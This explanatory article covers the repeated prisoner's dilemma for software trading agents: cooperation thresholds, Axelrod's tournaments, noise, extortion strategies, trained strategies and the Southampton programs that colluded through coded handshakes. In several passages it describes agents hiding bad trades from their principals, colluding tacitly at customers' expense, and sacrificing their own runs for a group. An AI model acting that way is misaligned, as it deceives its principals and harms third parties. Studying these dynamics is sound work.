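# Cooperation, cheating and secrecy among interacting AI agents: what the repeated prisoner's dilemma explains

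## What is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and when does cooperation pay?

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two players meet many times, and at each meeting each player chooses whether to cooperate or take advantage of the other. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the underlying game at the RAND Corporation in 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker then added the story of two prisoners who can each confess or stay silent. Researchers have since applied the model to arms spending, markets and computer programs that deal with each other on someone's behalf.

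Two such programs, A and B, might agree on a swap every day. A works for a firm with spare computing time, and B works for a firm with useful data. Each day, each program either delivers what it promised or sends nothing. They send at the same moment, so neither can wait to see what the other does. Each program is an *agent*, a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, and the firm it acts for is its *principal*. The table gives the points each agent earns in a day, with A's first.

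| | B delivers | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A delivers** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delivering is the cooperative move and cheating is *defection*. Game theorists label the four payoffs T (the temptation to cheat a cooperator, 5), R (the reward for mutual cooperation, 3), P (the punishment for mutual defection, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a cheat, 0). Any game in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. The repeated version usually also requires that 2R > T + S. Here 6 exceeds 5, so two agents that always deliver earn more than two that take turns cheating each other.

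### One round

Suppose A and B will meet only once. If B delivers, A earns 5 points by cheating and 3 by delivering. If B cheats, A earns 1 by cheating and 0 by delivering. Cheating is better for A in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. In technical terms, defection strictly dominates cooperation. The same holds for B, so both cheat and earn 1 point each, when they could have earned 3 each by delivering.

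Letting one side go first does not produce cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the example of a car buyer who pays before the seller hands over the title. The seller then does better by keeping both the money and the title, so a buyer who foresees this does not pay. In the eighteenth century, David Hume described two farmers in the same position. Neither helps with the other's harvest because neither expects help in return, and both lose their corn.

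A *commitment*, meaning a promise backed by something that penalizes breaking it or makes breaking it impossible, does help. If each agent first puts down a deposit of more than 2 points, which it loses by cheating, then cheating a partner that delivers earns less than 3 points and cheating a partner that cheats earns less than 0, so delivering becomes the dominant move. But someone has to hold the deposits and judge who cheated. The repeated game is interesting largely because it can sometimes sustain cooperation without such a person.

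### A known last round

Repetition gives each agent a way to punish cheating. If B cheats today, A can refuse to deliver tomorrow. Whether this threat is enough to sustain cooperation depends on whether the agents know when their dealings will end.

Suppose the contract runs for exactly ten days. On day ten no later rounds remain, so the agents face the one-round game and both cheat. On day nine they know that both will cheat on day ten whatever they do now, so they have no reason to cooperate and both cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to day eight and every day before it. This argument is called *backward induction*, and it leaves each agent with 10 points instead of the 30 it would have had from steady delivery. The agents don't need to know the exact end date, because the argument can start from any day that both know the trade cannot run past.

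In long games of fixed length, people mostly cooperate until the last few rounds, much as they do when the length is open. The proof that rational players would defect throughout depends on strong assumptions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Each player must be certain that the other is rational and equally certain. Each must also keep expecting defection in the next round, even after a long run of cooperation that the theory had ruled out. Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if a player sees even a small chance that the other simply answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, both can rationally cooperate until close to the end.

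A more recent reply limits how a player can deviate. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) considers a player that follows *grim trigger*, which means cooperating until the first defection and then defecting for ever. The player may depart from this rule, but only with the same probability at every point in the game, so it cannot save its cheating for the last day. A lapse gains 2 points on the day it happens and loses 2 on every day that remains. If the chance of lapsing is small and constant, a lapse is about equally likely on any day, and with the payoffs above the average loss matches or exceeds the gain in any game of three rounds or more. Cooperation survives, but only because the player cannot choose to defect on the last day alone, which is the step that backward induction starts from. This assumption may suit a program with one fixed habit, but it is a poor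 fit for a program that can count the days left on a contract.

### How much the future has to matter

When there is no known last day, the agents have some chance of trading again after each round, called the *discount factor* and written δ (delta). δ can also be the weight that an agent gives to the next round's points relative to this round's, because the arithmetic is the same. The trade lasts two rounds on average when δ = 0.5 and ten when δ = 0.9.

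A *strategy* is a rule that gives a player's move after every possible history, and an *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. When do two grim-trigger strategies form an equilibrium?

If A delivers every day to a partner that plays grim trigger, it earns

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

If A cheats today, it earns 5 once. B then cheats for ever after, and A can do no better than cheat back for 1 point a round:

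5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Delivering is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. In letters, the condition is

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

Waiting before cheating doesn't change the result, since A faces the same comparison every day. An agent can always secure at least 1 point a round by cheating, so a partner can threaten nothing worse than permanent mutual defection. At these payoffs, 0.5 is therefore the lowest patience that can sustain unbroken mutual cooperation, whatever the threat.

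Both agents have to meet the condition. If B's principal plans to leave the market next week, B's δ is low, and A's patience is not enough to sustain cooperation. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2010) studies players who do not know each other's δ. To cooperate, a patient player must think it likely enough that the other is patient too, and likely enough that the other thinks the same of it, and so on through every level of belief. Two patient agents can therefore fail to cooperate because they are too unsure of each other's patience or beliefs.

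*Tit-for-tat* is a milder strategy that cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move. It became famous through computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod around 1980. Because it forgives, it is open to a kind of cheating that grim trigger rules out. A can cheat on day one, deliver on day two while B retaliates, cheat again on day three once B has returned to delivering, and so on. A then earns 5, 0, 5, 0, …, worth 5 / (1 − δ²) in total. Steady delivery earns 3 / (1 − δ), which is at least as good only when 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3, so mutual tit-for-tat needs more patience than mutual grim trigger. At δ = 0.6, for instance, alternating earns about 7.8 points, steady delivery 7.5, and cheating every day only 6.5.

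Tit-for-tat has a second weakness, which appears at the values of δ where the first disappears. If A cheats once by accident, B has to retaliate, and the two then take turns cheating each other forever, which is worth 5 / (1 − δ²) to B. If B let the matter go, they would return at once to cooperation, worth 3 / (1 − δ), which is more whenever δ is above 2/3. Patient players therefore do better by not carrying out the threat on which tit-for-tat depends. This means tit-for-tat fails the usual test, *subgame perfection*, which requires strategies to be best replies after every possible history, including histories that should never occur. Grim trigger passes because once both players are cheating forever, neither gains by stopping.

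These thresholds are for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. In a swap where each agent's item is worth 1 to itself and 3 to the other, an agent that cheats a cooperator ends up with both items and earns 4. Both thresholds fall to 1/3.

### The folk theorem, and what it costs

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat are two of an enormous number of strategies, and the *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it, covers them all. If the players are patient enough, any pattern of play can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each player, on average, more than it could guarantee itself against a hostile opponent. As with grim trigger, the proof has everyone follow the pattern and punish anyone who departs from it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that for two players the result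 holds even if the equilibrium must be subgame perfect.

Each trading agent can guarantee itself 1 point a round. Always delivering is an equilibrium if δ is high enough, and always cheating is an equilibrium at any δ. Much less attractive bargains can also be equilibria. Suppose both agents deliver in odd rounds, but in even rounds B delivers and A cheats. A averages about 4 points a round and B about 1.5. Although B is being exploited, it does best to accept this if δ is at least 0.85, because the alternative is 1 point a round.

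The theorem explains how self-interested agents could cooperate but gives very little idea of whether they will, because it allows so many equilibria. The economist Jean Tirole called this abundance an "embarrassment of riches". The problem remains in games of fixed length where players have a little doubt about each other's rationality. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that varying the kind of irrationality players suspect can again produce the whole range of outcomes.

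Experiments suggest that people learn to cooperate more when another round is likely and less when it is unlikely. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. They estimated how often people would cooperate in the opening round at payoffs where the grim-trigger threshold is a 1/3 chance of another round. Between a person's first and fifteenth games, cooperation fell from 49% to 20% when the chance of another round was about 0.1, and rose from 62% to 81% when it was about 0.9. An earlier experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that cooperation falls to low levels as players gain experience if it cannot be an equilibrium.

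Even above the threshold, cooperation became common in the pooled data only where it was a good choice for a player unsure what the other would do. If trading agent A thinks B is equally likely to play grim trigger or to cheat every day, grim trigger is A's better choice only when δ is at least 0.6, above the 0.5 threshold. Such doubt is reasonable, at least about human partners, because most people in these experiments choose grim trigger, tit-for-tat or constant defection, according to *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023).

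Results for people may not apply to programs, which get their strategies differently. A programmer may write the strategy, or the program may learn it through *reinforcement learning*, a form of training in which it tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn more reward. Researchers usually call a strategy learned this way a *policy*. A *language-model agent* is a large language model, trained on huge amounts of text, that acts through messages and software tools, and perhaps nobody has given it a strategy for this game. Under the folk theorem, all three kinds of program could end up almost anywhere between full cooperation and none.

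### Honour and secrets

An agent that keeps its bargains because δ is 0.9 is only looking after its own interests. *Honour* here means keeping a promise when the agent would gain more by breaking it. Steady delivery in the middle of a long trading relationship is no evidence of honour, since an agent playing grim trigger would deliver just as steadily. Delivery on a day that both agents know is the last is much better evidence.

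*Secret-keeping* means withholding information from someone, whether or not the principal wants it withheld. An agent keeps a secret when it refuses to tell a rival its principal's highest price, and also when it hides a bad trade from its principal. Secrecy affects the game because every threat described above depends on the other player discovering a defection. Grim trigger does not deter an agent that can conceal its cheating.

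### What the model leaves out

Real traders often cannot tell whether they have been cheated, because a delivery may go astray or be misread. If each side's delivery fails by accident one time in a hundred, two grim-trigger players will stop cooperating for good after about fifty rounds on average. The web page *Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* draws the usual conclusion that a strategy must forgive to succeed under such noise. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) shows that a version of the theorem still holds when players see only an unreliable public result of each other's moves. Its central condition is, roughly, that the result must let players tell one player's cheating from another's, because otherwise they cannot direct the punishment at the cheater.

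The model also has only two players. In a market with a thousand agents, A may never meet B again, in which case threatening to withhold tomorrow's delivery won't deter B. Other agents would have to punish B, so they would need to hear what B did and have some reason to act on it. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys models of this kind, in which the extent of cooperation depends on who meets whom, what they know about each other and which rewards and punishments are feasible.

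Finally, the table counts points only for A and B. That does little harm when they swap data for computing time. But suppose the two agents sell the same product and "cooperate" means keeping the price high. The algebra and the threshold of 0.5 stay the same, but customers now pay for the agents' mutual reward. *Collusion* is cooperation between agents that harms a third party or goes against their principals' instructions. It is *tacit* when the agents reach it without any message or agreement. The derivation for grim trigger did not require A and B to communicate, so their collusion could be tacit.

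## Which strategies do well, and what defeats them?

Under the folk theorem, patient players can settle into almost any pattern of play, so the theorem is little help to a programmer who has to choose one strategy for agent A without knowing what B's programmer has chosen. In 1979 Robert Axelrod studied this problem by inviting researchers who had worked on the prisoner's dilemma to send him computer programs, which he then played against each other.

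### Axelrod's two tournaments

The first tournament had 14 entries. Each played 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program called RANDOM, which cooperated half the time. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, so two programs that always cooperated would score 600 each and two that always cheated would score 200 each. Axelrod ranked the programs by their total points over all matches, so a program got no extra credit for outscoring a particular opponent.

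Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, which won with an average of 504 points a match. RANDOM came last with 276. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning that they were never the first to defect, at least before the closing rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, and the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs earned about 600 points when they played each other, while the others lost points through repeated retaliation.

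Tit-for-tat defects only after the other player has defected, so it can tie with that player but never outscore them. It won the tournament by scoring fairly well with nearly everyone.

Axelrod then sent out an analysis of these results and invited new entries. The second tournament had 63 programs, and entrants no longer knew when a match would end. The announced chance of stopping after each round was 0.00346, equivalent to a discount factor of about 0.997. In practice, Axelrod drew five match lengths in advance, averaging 151 rounds, and used them for every pair. Anyone could enter a program designed to beat tit-for-tat, but tit-for-tat won again.

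Axelrod credited tit-for-tat's success to four properties. It is *nice*, meaning it never cheats first. It is *retaliatory*, which discourages the other player from continuing to cheat. It is *forgiving*, because it stops punishing the other player after a single cooperative move. And it is *clear*, so the other player can work out that it will cooperate if they do. Among other advice, he warned players not to envy the other player's score and not to be too clever.

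### How much depended on the other entrants?

The usual objection is that tit-for-tat won against those particular programs under that particular scoring rule. The table for the first tournament supports this. Axelrod called two of the lower-placed programs "kingmakers" because the order of the eight nice programs depended largely on their scores against these two. Tit-for-tat earned 597 points against one of them, Graaskamp's program, while the runner-up, by Tideman and Chieruzzi, earned 310. Without the scores against Graaskamp's program, the runner-up would have finished first comfortably.

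Rapoport and colleagues also changed the format by dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sending each group's winner to a final. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments, against 30% for Tideman and Chieruzzi's program and 25% for a third nice program. Those two programs had each earned 600 points against tit-for-tat, which scored 595. These are the scores that result when a program cheats tit-for-tat in the last two of 200 rounds. That small advantage is enough to decide a final among programs that otherwise cooperate throughout. But the eight nice programs together won 99.7% of the tournaments, so the change of format weakened the case for tit-for-tat much more than the case for niceness.

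Ranking programs by matches won would have changed the results far more. Tit-for-tat would have come last in the first tournament, with no wins, and the ranking by wins had almost no relation to the ranking by points. A 2004 tournament had 223 entries, including some from a Southampton team whose programs recognised each other by coded opening moves. In that tournament, programs that won more matches tended to score fewer points (a correlation of −0.45).

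How well a strategy does also depends on the payoffs. In one version that people have played in the laboratory, T, R, P and S are 50, 1, −1 and −50, which puts the grim-trigger threshold at 49/51, or about 0.96. Rapoport and colleagues suspect that tit-for-tat might not win a tournament with these payoffs, since one defection can cancel the gains from many rounds of cooperation.

There is better evidence for the second tournament, because most of the original code survives. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the Fortran programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repeats. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original, won 31%. It plays much like tit-for-tat but can escape from long cycles of retaliation, and every 25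 rounds it checks whether the other player seems to be random or hostile. So tit-for-tat was the most likely winner, but Borufsen's program might well have won with other random numbers. The original runner-up fell to twelfth place, possibly because of a programming bug the team found and corrected.

The field was also unusually cooperative, with programs cooperating in 75% of their moves. Knight and colleagues point out that many entrants had read about the first tournament and designed programs that resembled tit-for-tat or worked well with it. When the team added up to four newer strategies to the original 63, in every possible combination, tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of the time. When they added all 209 newer strategies at once, tit-for-tat did not finish in the top 16.

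The newer strategies come from an open-source library called Axelrod-Python, which allows much larger comparisons. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), a study of how language models play the game, counts 240 strategies in it. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) used 195 of them in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*. They drew a random set of strategies 11,400 times and ran four kinds of tournament with each set: with and without noise, and with a fixed or a random number of rounds. No strategy did well everywhere. But in most kinds of tournament, the winner tended to cooperate about as often as the average player there. Tit-for-tat comes close to this rate automatically because it copies whoever it meets, which may explain its early success.

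Glynatsi and colleagues keep half of Axelrod's advice, with conditions. Being nice helps when matches are long or free of noise, and players should reciprocate, but more harshly in short matches and more generously in noisy ones. They reverse his two warnings, arguing that it helps to be a little envious, meaning willing to take advantage of a weak opponent, and that it is fine to be clever.

### One mistaken move

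Axelrod's programs never made a move by accident. If agents sometimes do, one accidental failure to deliver is enough to make two tit-for-tat players take turns cheating each other until another accident happens.

The long-run cost is easy to work out. If errors are rare, two tit-for-tat players are always in one of three phases. Either both cooperate and earn 3 each, or they take turns cheating and average 2.5, or both cheat and earn 1. Each phase lasts until the next error. An error during cooperation starts the alternation, as does an error during mutual cheating. An error during the alternation leads to full cooperation if the player who was about to cheat delivers by mistake, and to mutual cheating if the player who was about to deliver fails to. These two errors are equally likely, so over time the players spend half their rounds alternating and a quarter in each of the other phases:

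¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

Two players who chose each move by tossing a coin would average the same. Making errors rarer lengthens each phase but doesn't raise this average. With an error rate of 1% per move, a phase lasts about 50 rounds, and with 0.1% it lasts about 500. Two players who start out cooperating and trade for only a few weeks may therefore never notice the problem.

*Generous tit-for-tat* ends these feuds by cooperating with some probability g after the other player defects. It always cooperates after the other player cooperates. If g is 1/3, a feud ends after two retaliations on average. With a 1% error rate, two such players each average about 2.97 points a round.

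If a player forgives too often, the other player can take advantage. Suppose B plays generous tit-for-tat and A cheats once, then goes back to cooperating. A gains 2 points in the first round. In the next round B retaliates with probability 1 − g, and if it does, A loses the 3 points it would otherwise have earned. A patient player therefore gains nothing by cheating as long as 3(1 − g) ≥ 2, so g can be at most 1/3 at these payoffs. Even with g = 1/3, generous tit-for-tat does badly against a player that always defects, averaging 0.67 points a round while the defector averages 2.33. Ordinary tit-for-tat loses to the same player only in the first round.

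*Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 1 or 0. Suppose A and B both use it, and A cheats by accident. A earns 5, so it cheats again, while B earns 0, so it switches to cheating. Both then earn 1 and switch, so they are cooperating again two rounds after the mistake. Unlike either form of tit-for-tat, win-stay, lose-shift will also exploit a player that always cooperates, because once it cheats by accident, it earns 5 every round and keeps cheating.

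Its weakness is that it punishes too lightly. Against constant defection it keeps switching back to cooperation, so the defector earns 5 and 1 in turn, an average of 3, which is the same as it would earn from mutual cooperation. At these payoffs, a player that values future rounds even slightly less than the present one does better by defecting. If the temptation payoff were somewhat smaller, say 4 instead of 5, the punishment would be enough to deter patient players.

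*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that in simulations of evolution among strategies, generous tit-for-tat succeeded tit-for-tat as the champion, followed by win-stay, lose-shift. Tournament results are less tidy. When Knight and colleagues reran Axelrod's second tournament with 1% noise, cooperation fell from 75% to 65% of moves, and Borufsen's program, in tenth place, finished ahead of tit-for-tat. The winner cooperated less than the average player (61% of the time), and tit-for-tat cooperated more (70%). The team acknowledge that the rerun is slightly unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would have allowed for errors if the rules had included them.

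The case for generosity is therefore weaker against a mix of strategies than between two cooperative players. In the noisy tournaments of Glynatsi and colleagues, strategies that cooperated more often after being cheated tended to rank lower (a correlation of 0.34 with rank, where a larger number means a worse place). The researchers base their advice to be generous under noise mainly on the winning strategies, few of which retaliated every time. Some forgiveness seems to help a strategy that otherwise protects itself well, but a strategy that forgives everyone is likely to do badly.

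### Extortion

All the strategies in the last few paragraphs look back only one round. Game theorists call them *memory-one* strategies. Four numbers describe each one, giving the probability of cooperating after each possible result of the last round. In the table below, C stands for cooperation and D for defection, with the player's own move first.

| Strategy | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD |
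|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that some simple strategies can force an opponent to accept an unfair share. After thirty years of work on such strategies, researchers had generally assumed that none could. Some of the memory-one strategies they found fix the opponent's long-run score whatever the opponent does, and others enforce a straight-line relation between the two players' scores. The second kind includes *extortion* strategies, which claim a fixed multiple of the other player's gains. Both kinds are called *zero-determinant* strategies, after a step in the proof.

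A player's *surplus* is the points it earns above 1, the payoff for mutual cheating. Playing the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) guarantees A an average surplus three times B's. The next table shows where the numbers come from.

| Last round (A, B) | A's surplus | B's surplus | A's surplus minus 3 × B's | A's chance of cooperating next | Change from A's last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
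| C, D | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| D, C | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is A's chance of cooperating next minus A's last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. After mutual cooperation, for example, it is 11/13 − 1 = −4/26. Over a long game these changes must average out to zero, because A's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever. Every entry in the last column is 1/26 of the entry in the fourth, so the fourth column must also average out to zero. This means that A's average surplus is three times B's. B's moves affect how often each row occurs, but they cannot change this relation.

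If B always cooperates, the balance requires A to cooperate in 7 rounds out of 11 and cheat in the other 4. A then averages 41/11, or about 3.73 points, and B averages 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses are 2.73 and 0.91. A does better than it would from honest trading, and B does much worse. But as long as A sticks to its strategy, B has no better reply than to keep cooperating. B can raise its own score only by raising A's three times as fast, and if B cheats every round, both average 1 point.

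B could still refuse in the hope that A will change its mind. A would lose more than B from a refusal, 2.73 points a round against 0.91, so A's threat works only if B believes that A will not reconsider, which is easy to believe of a fixed program.

An extortioner gains almost nothing against tit-for-tat, but tit-for-tat also scores less than it could. In a long game, tit-for-tat gets the same average score as its opponent. The extortioner keeps its surplus above 1 point a round at three times its opponent's, and the two surpluses can be equal only if both are zero. Both players therefore average 1 point a round, less than the 1.91 that B could have had by giving in.

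### What happens when extortion spreads

Two extortioners do just as badly together. Each strategy requires its owner's surplus to be three times the other's, so both surpluses must again be zero. The main reply to Press and Dyson, from researchers who study evolution, is based on this result. If players copy whatever is doing well, extortion spreads, and then extortioners increasingly meet each other and earn 1 point a round. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* makes this argument, and Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, likewise describe extortion as unstable once imitation has made it widespread.

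Extortioners may even help cooperation get started. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) reports that in reasonably large populations they help cooperation evolve but are not the lasting outcome. The example above suggests how. In a population of constant defectors, an extortioner earns about 1 point a round, the same as everyone else, so it can spread by chance. Once extortioners are common, a player that always cooperates earns 1.91 against them while they earn 1 against each other, so cooperating gives a player a higher score, which it never did among the defectors.

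This argument assumes that extortioners have to deal with each other. Hilbe and colleagues looked at two separate populations that adapt to each other, such as hosts and the organisms living inside them. Extortion did particularly well there, and it favoured the population that evolved more slowly. A fixed program dealing with people is in much the same position as the slower population, because only the people adapt. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against extortionate and generous computer strategies. When the games were long and people knew that they faced a computer, extortion earned more than generosity. Over half of the extortionate programs ended with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. Extortion looks like a poor strategy for a whole market of agents to adopt, but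 quite a good one for a single agent whose customers have to adjust to it.

Tournaments resemble the first case more than the second, since the entrants include extortioners, retaliators and many others that do not give in. When Knight and colleagues added a set of zero-determinant strategies and some of their rivals to Axelrod's second tournament, the zero-determinant strategies were spread throughout the ranking. The winner was a generous zero-determinant strategy, which accepts the larger share of any loss when cooperation breaks down. Generous tit-for-tat came third and tit-for-tat fourth.

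### Training a program to win

People designed the strategies described so far. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used a computer to search for better ones. They began with general forms that could represent many strategies. One was a lookup table with 64 entries, each C or D, which gave a move for every combination of the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and the player's own last two. Others included small neural networks and finite-state machines, which switch between a limited number of internal states and choose a move in each.

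For most of these forms the team used an evolutionary algorithm. By default it started with 40 versions of a strategy and played each one many times against a large pool of opponents from the Axelrod library. It kept the ten with the highest scores, replaced the rest by combining and randomly altering strategies, and repeated the process for 500 generations. The team calls this reinforcement learning in a broad sense, because high-scoring strategies survive. All the learning took place before the tournament, so during a match a strategy responded to its opponent's moves but did not change its own rules.

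The team then ran a tournament of 176 strategies, with 200 rounds to a match, and repeated it 50,000 times. Trained strategies took the first 11 places. The best was a lookup table, which averaged 2.955 points a round. Tit-for-tat never came first.

The top three strategies had learned never to defect first, to cooperate fully with other strong strategies and to retaliate quickly against weak ones. One of the simpler trained strategies shows how this can also bring in extra points. It is a memory-one strategy with cooperation probabilities of 1, 0.52, 0 and 0.12, so it keeps cooperating as long as the other player does. If the other player defects, it retaliates about half the time. If the other player cooperates despite the retaliation, it keeps defecting. Against a player that retaliates, this soon becomes unprofitable, and the strategy has some chance of returning to cooperation. Against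 a player that never retaliates, it collects 5 points a round. This is the "little envy" that Glynatsi and colleagues recommend. Unlike extortion, it doesn't disrupt cooperation that is already established.

Winning individual matches was again a poor guide to the final ranking. Constant defection outscored its opponent in about 162 of its 175 matches, and one extortion strategy did so in about 151, but neither was among the top 15 by points.

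Adding noise, a 5% chance that any move would flip, changed the ranking. DBS, which human researchers had designed to tell accidental defections from deliberate ones, came first with an average of 2.573 points a round. A neural network and a finite-state machine that the team had trained with noise came next, with 2.534 and 2.515. The lookup table that won without noise dropped out of the top 15. Harper and colleagues think that a table based on the last two rounds has too little information to distinguish an accident from a test, an apology or a retaliation. DBS, however, did not win at 1% noise with its standard settings.

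The trained strategies had practised against many of the opponents they later faced, which may have inflated their results. The random fields used by Glynatsi and colleagues partly address this, since a strategy could not count on meeting any particular opponent, but the opponents still came from the same library. Trained strategies still did well in these fields, and those trained with noise held up best when conditions changed. The finite-state machine trained at 5% noise typically finished in the top 5% in all four kinds of tournament, including those without noise.

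Axelrod's original programs are a somewhat harder test for the trained strategies, because most of them were not in the library when the team did the training. In Knight and colleagues' 272-strategy tournament, which included all 63 of the originals, trained strategies took 11 of the top 16 places and the same lookup table came first. The old programs did better with noise. The best of them finished fifth out of 272 at 1% noise and third at 5%, though it had ranked well below tit-for-tat in a tournament where nobody made mistakes.

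## Can programs cooperate by recognising each other or reading each other's code?

Tit-for-tat and the strategies that later overtook it respond only to how another player moves against them. A program could also try to work out what it is playing against, by looking for a signal in the other program's moves or, if the rules allow, reading its code. Reading code can make cooperation an equilibrium even in a single round, where a player would otherwise do better to defect.

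### A handshake made of moves

In 2004 Graham Kendall, a computer scientist at the University of Nottingham, ran a tournament to mark the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work. Axelrod had accepted one program per entrant, but Kendall let researchers enter several. Of the 223 entries, 112 came from one group at the University of Southampton, whose own paper, *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007), describes four teams of 28. *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grossman, 2004) put the group's entries at 60, and later accounts often repeat this figure.

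Every Southampton program opened each match with a fixed series of moves that worked as a password, whatever the other player did. It compared the other player's moves with its stored passwords. Each team had a leader and ordinary members, with different passwords. The table shows how the programs in the winning team played after the opening.

| | Against the leader | Against a member | Against an outsider |
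|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | cooperates | defects | plays tit-for-tat |
| **Member** | cooperates | cooperates | defects |

The leader therefore earned 5 points a round from each member, and the members earned nothing from the leader. An outsider could earn at most 1 point a round from a member.

One league of the tournament added noise, and Rogers and colleagues assume that one move in ten goes wrong. At that rate, two programs with plain seven-move passwords would recognise each other only 23% of the time, because all 14 moves must be correct. The group instead used an error-correcting code, which engineers use to send data over unreliable lines. It spreads a four-bit password over seven moves so that the receiver can repair any single mistake, which raises the success rate to 72%. For a second tournament in 2005, the group chose a 15-move code that can repair three mistakes, which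 raises the rate to 89%.

Southampton programs took the first three places in the league without noise, with 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 points. Grim trigger came fourth with 100,611. These scores come from *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Slany and Kienreich, who had entered rival teams. Many of the other Southampton programs finished near the bottom. The group's leader, Nick Jennings, told Grossman that about 20 programs would have been enough. In simulations by Rogers and colleagues, a team of five among 18 other players produced the winner 90% of the time without noise and 96% with it.

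### Was it cheating?

The group broke no rule. Kendall said nothing in the rules excluded such a strategy, and Slany and Kienreich report that the call for entries explicitly allowed programs to work together. Slany and Kienreich tested the organisers' tolerance much further with their own entries. They submitted one team with 11,110 numbered clones, but the organisers admitted only one of the clones. They submitted another set of programs under the name of an invented Romanian student and put deliberate mistakes in the covering email to make it look authentic.

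It was still collusion in the sense used here, because the members' constant defection lowered the scores of everyone outside the team. The University of Southampton (2004) itself announced "a solution that allows computer agents to collude". But the programs were obeying their principals, who had written the sacrifice into the code. In 2026, some agents gave up their own runs for a group, which raises the separate question of whether agents would make such a sacrifice without instructions.

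*Tit for Tat*, a Princeton CITP blog post written soon after the tournament, argues that Southampton's strategy only exploited a winner-take-all rule. The average Southampton program apparently scored less than tit-for-tat, as one would expect in a game without noise. A leader and a member together earn 5 points a round, while two tit-for-tat players together earn 6 without needing a password.

The objection is weaker when there is noise, because an accidental defection can set off repeated retaliation between tit-for-tat players, while programs that have recognised each other can ignore such accidents. In the noisy simulations of Rogers and colleagues, the team of five averaged 2.35 points a round, whereas five tit-for-tat players in their place would have averaged about 2.25. Even the team's ordinary members scored more than any outsider. So recognition can benefit a whole group, though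 a group that cared only about its total score would not need a leader.

### Copying the password

Anyone who learns a password made of moves can use it. An outsider that opened with the leader's password could collect 5 points a round from every member.

Evolutionary theorists call such a signal a *secret handshake*. Suppose a few players who cooperate only with those who give the signal appear in a population of defectors. They earn 3 points a round with each other, so they spread. A player that gives the signal and then defects earns 5 points a round from them, so it spreads too, until the signal no longer identifies cooperators. *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma*, by Thomas Wiseman and Okan Yilankaya, shows that in a model where sending the signal lowers a player's payoff, cooperation still occurs a positive fraction of the time, even when new kinds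 of player appear extremely rarely.

The Southampton programs had two defences against imitators. A member began defecting if a supposed fellow member did not cooperate after the opening, so copying the members' password was of little use. Copying the leader's password would have worked, but each pair of programs met only once, so an outsider had little chance to learn it. Slany and Kienreich had their programs repeat the handshake during the match, at irregular intervals that the leader announced in code. A program that copied only the opening would soon miss a handshake and be exposed. These defences would work less well among agents that deal with each other every day, because an outsider would have time to record the whole exchange.

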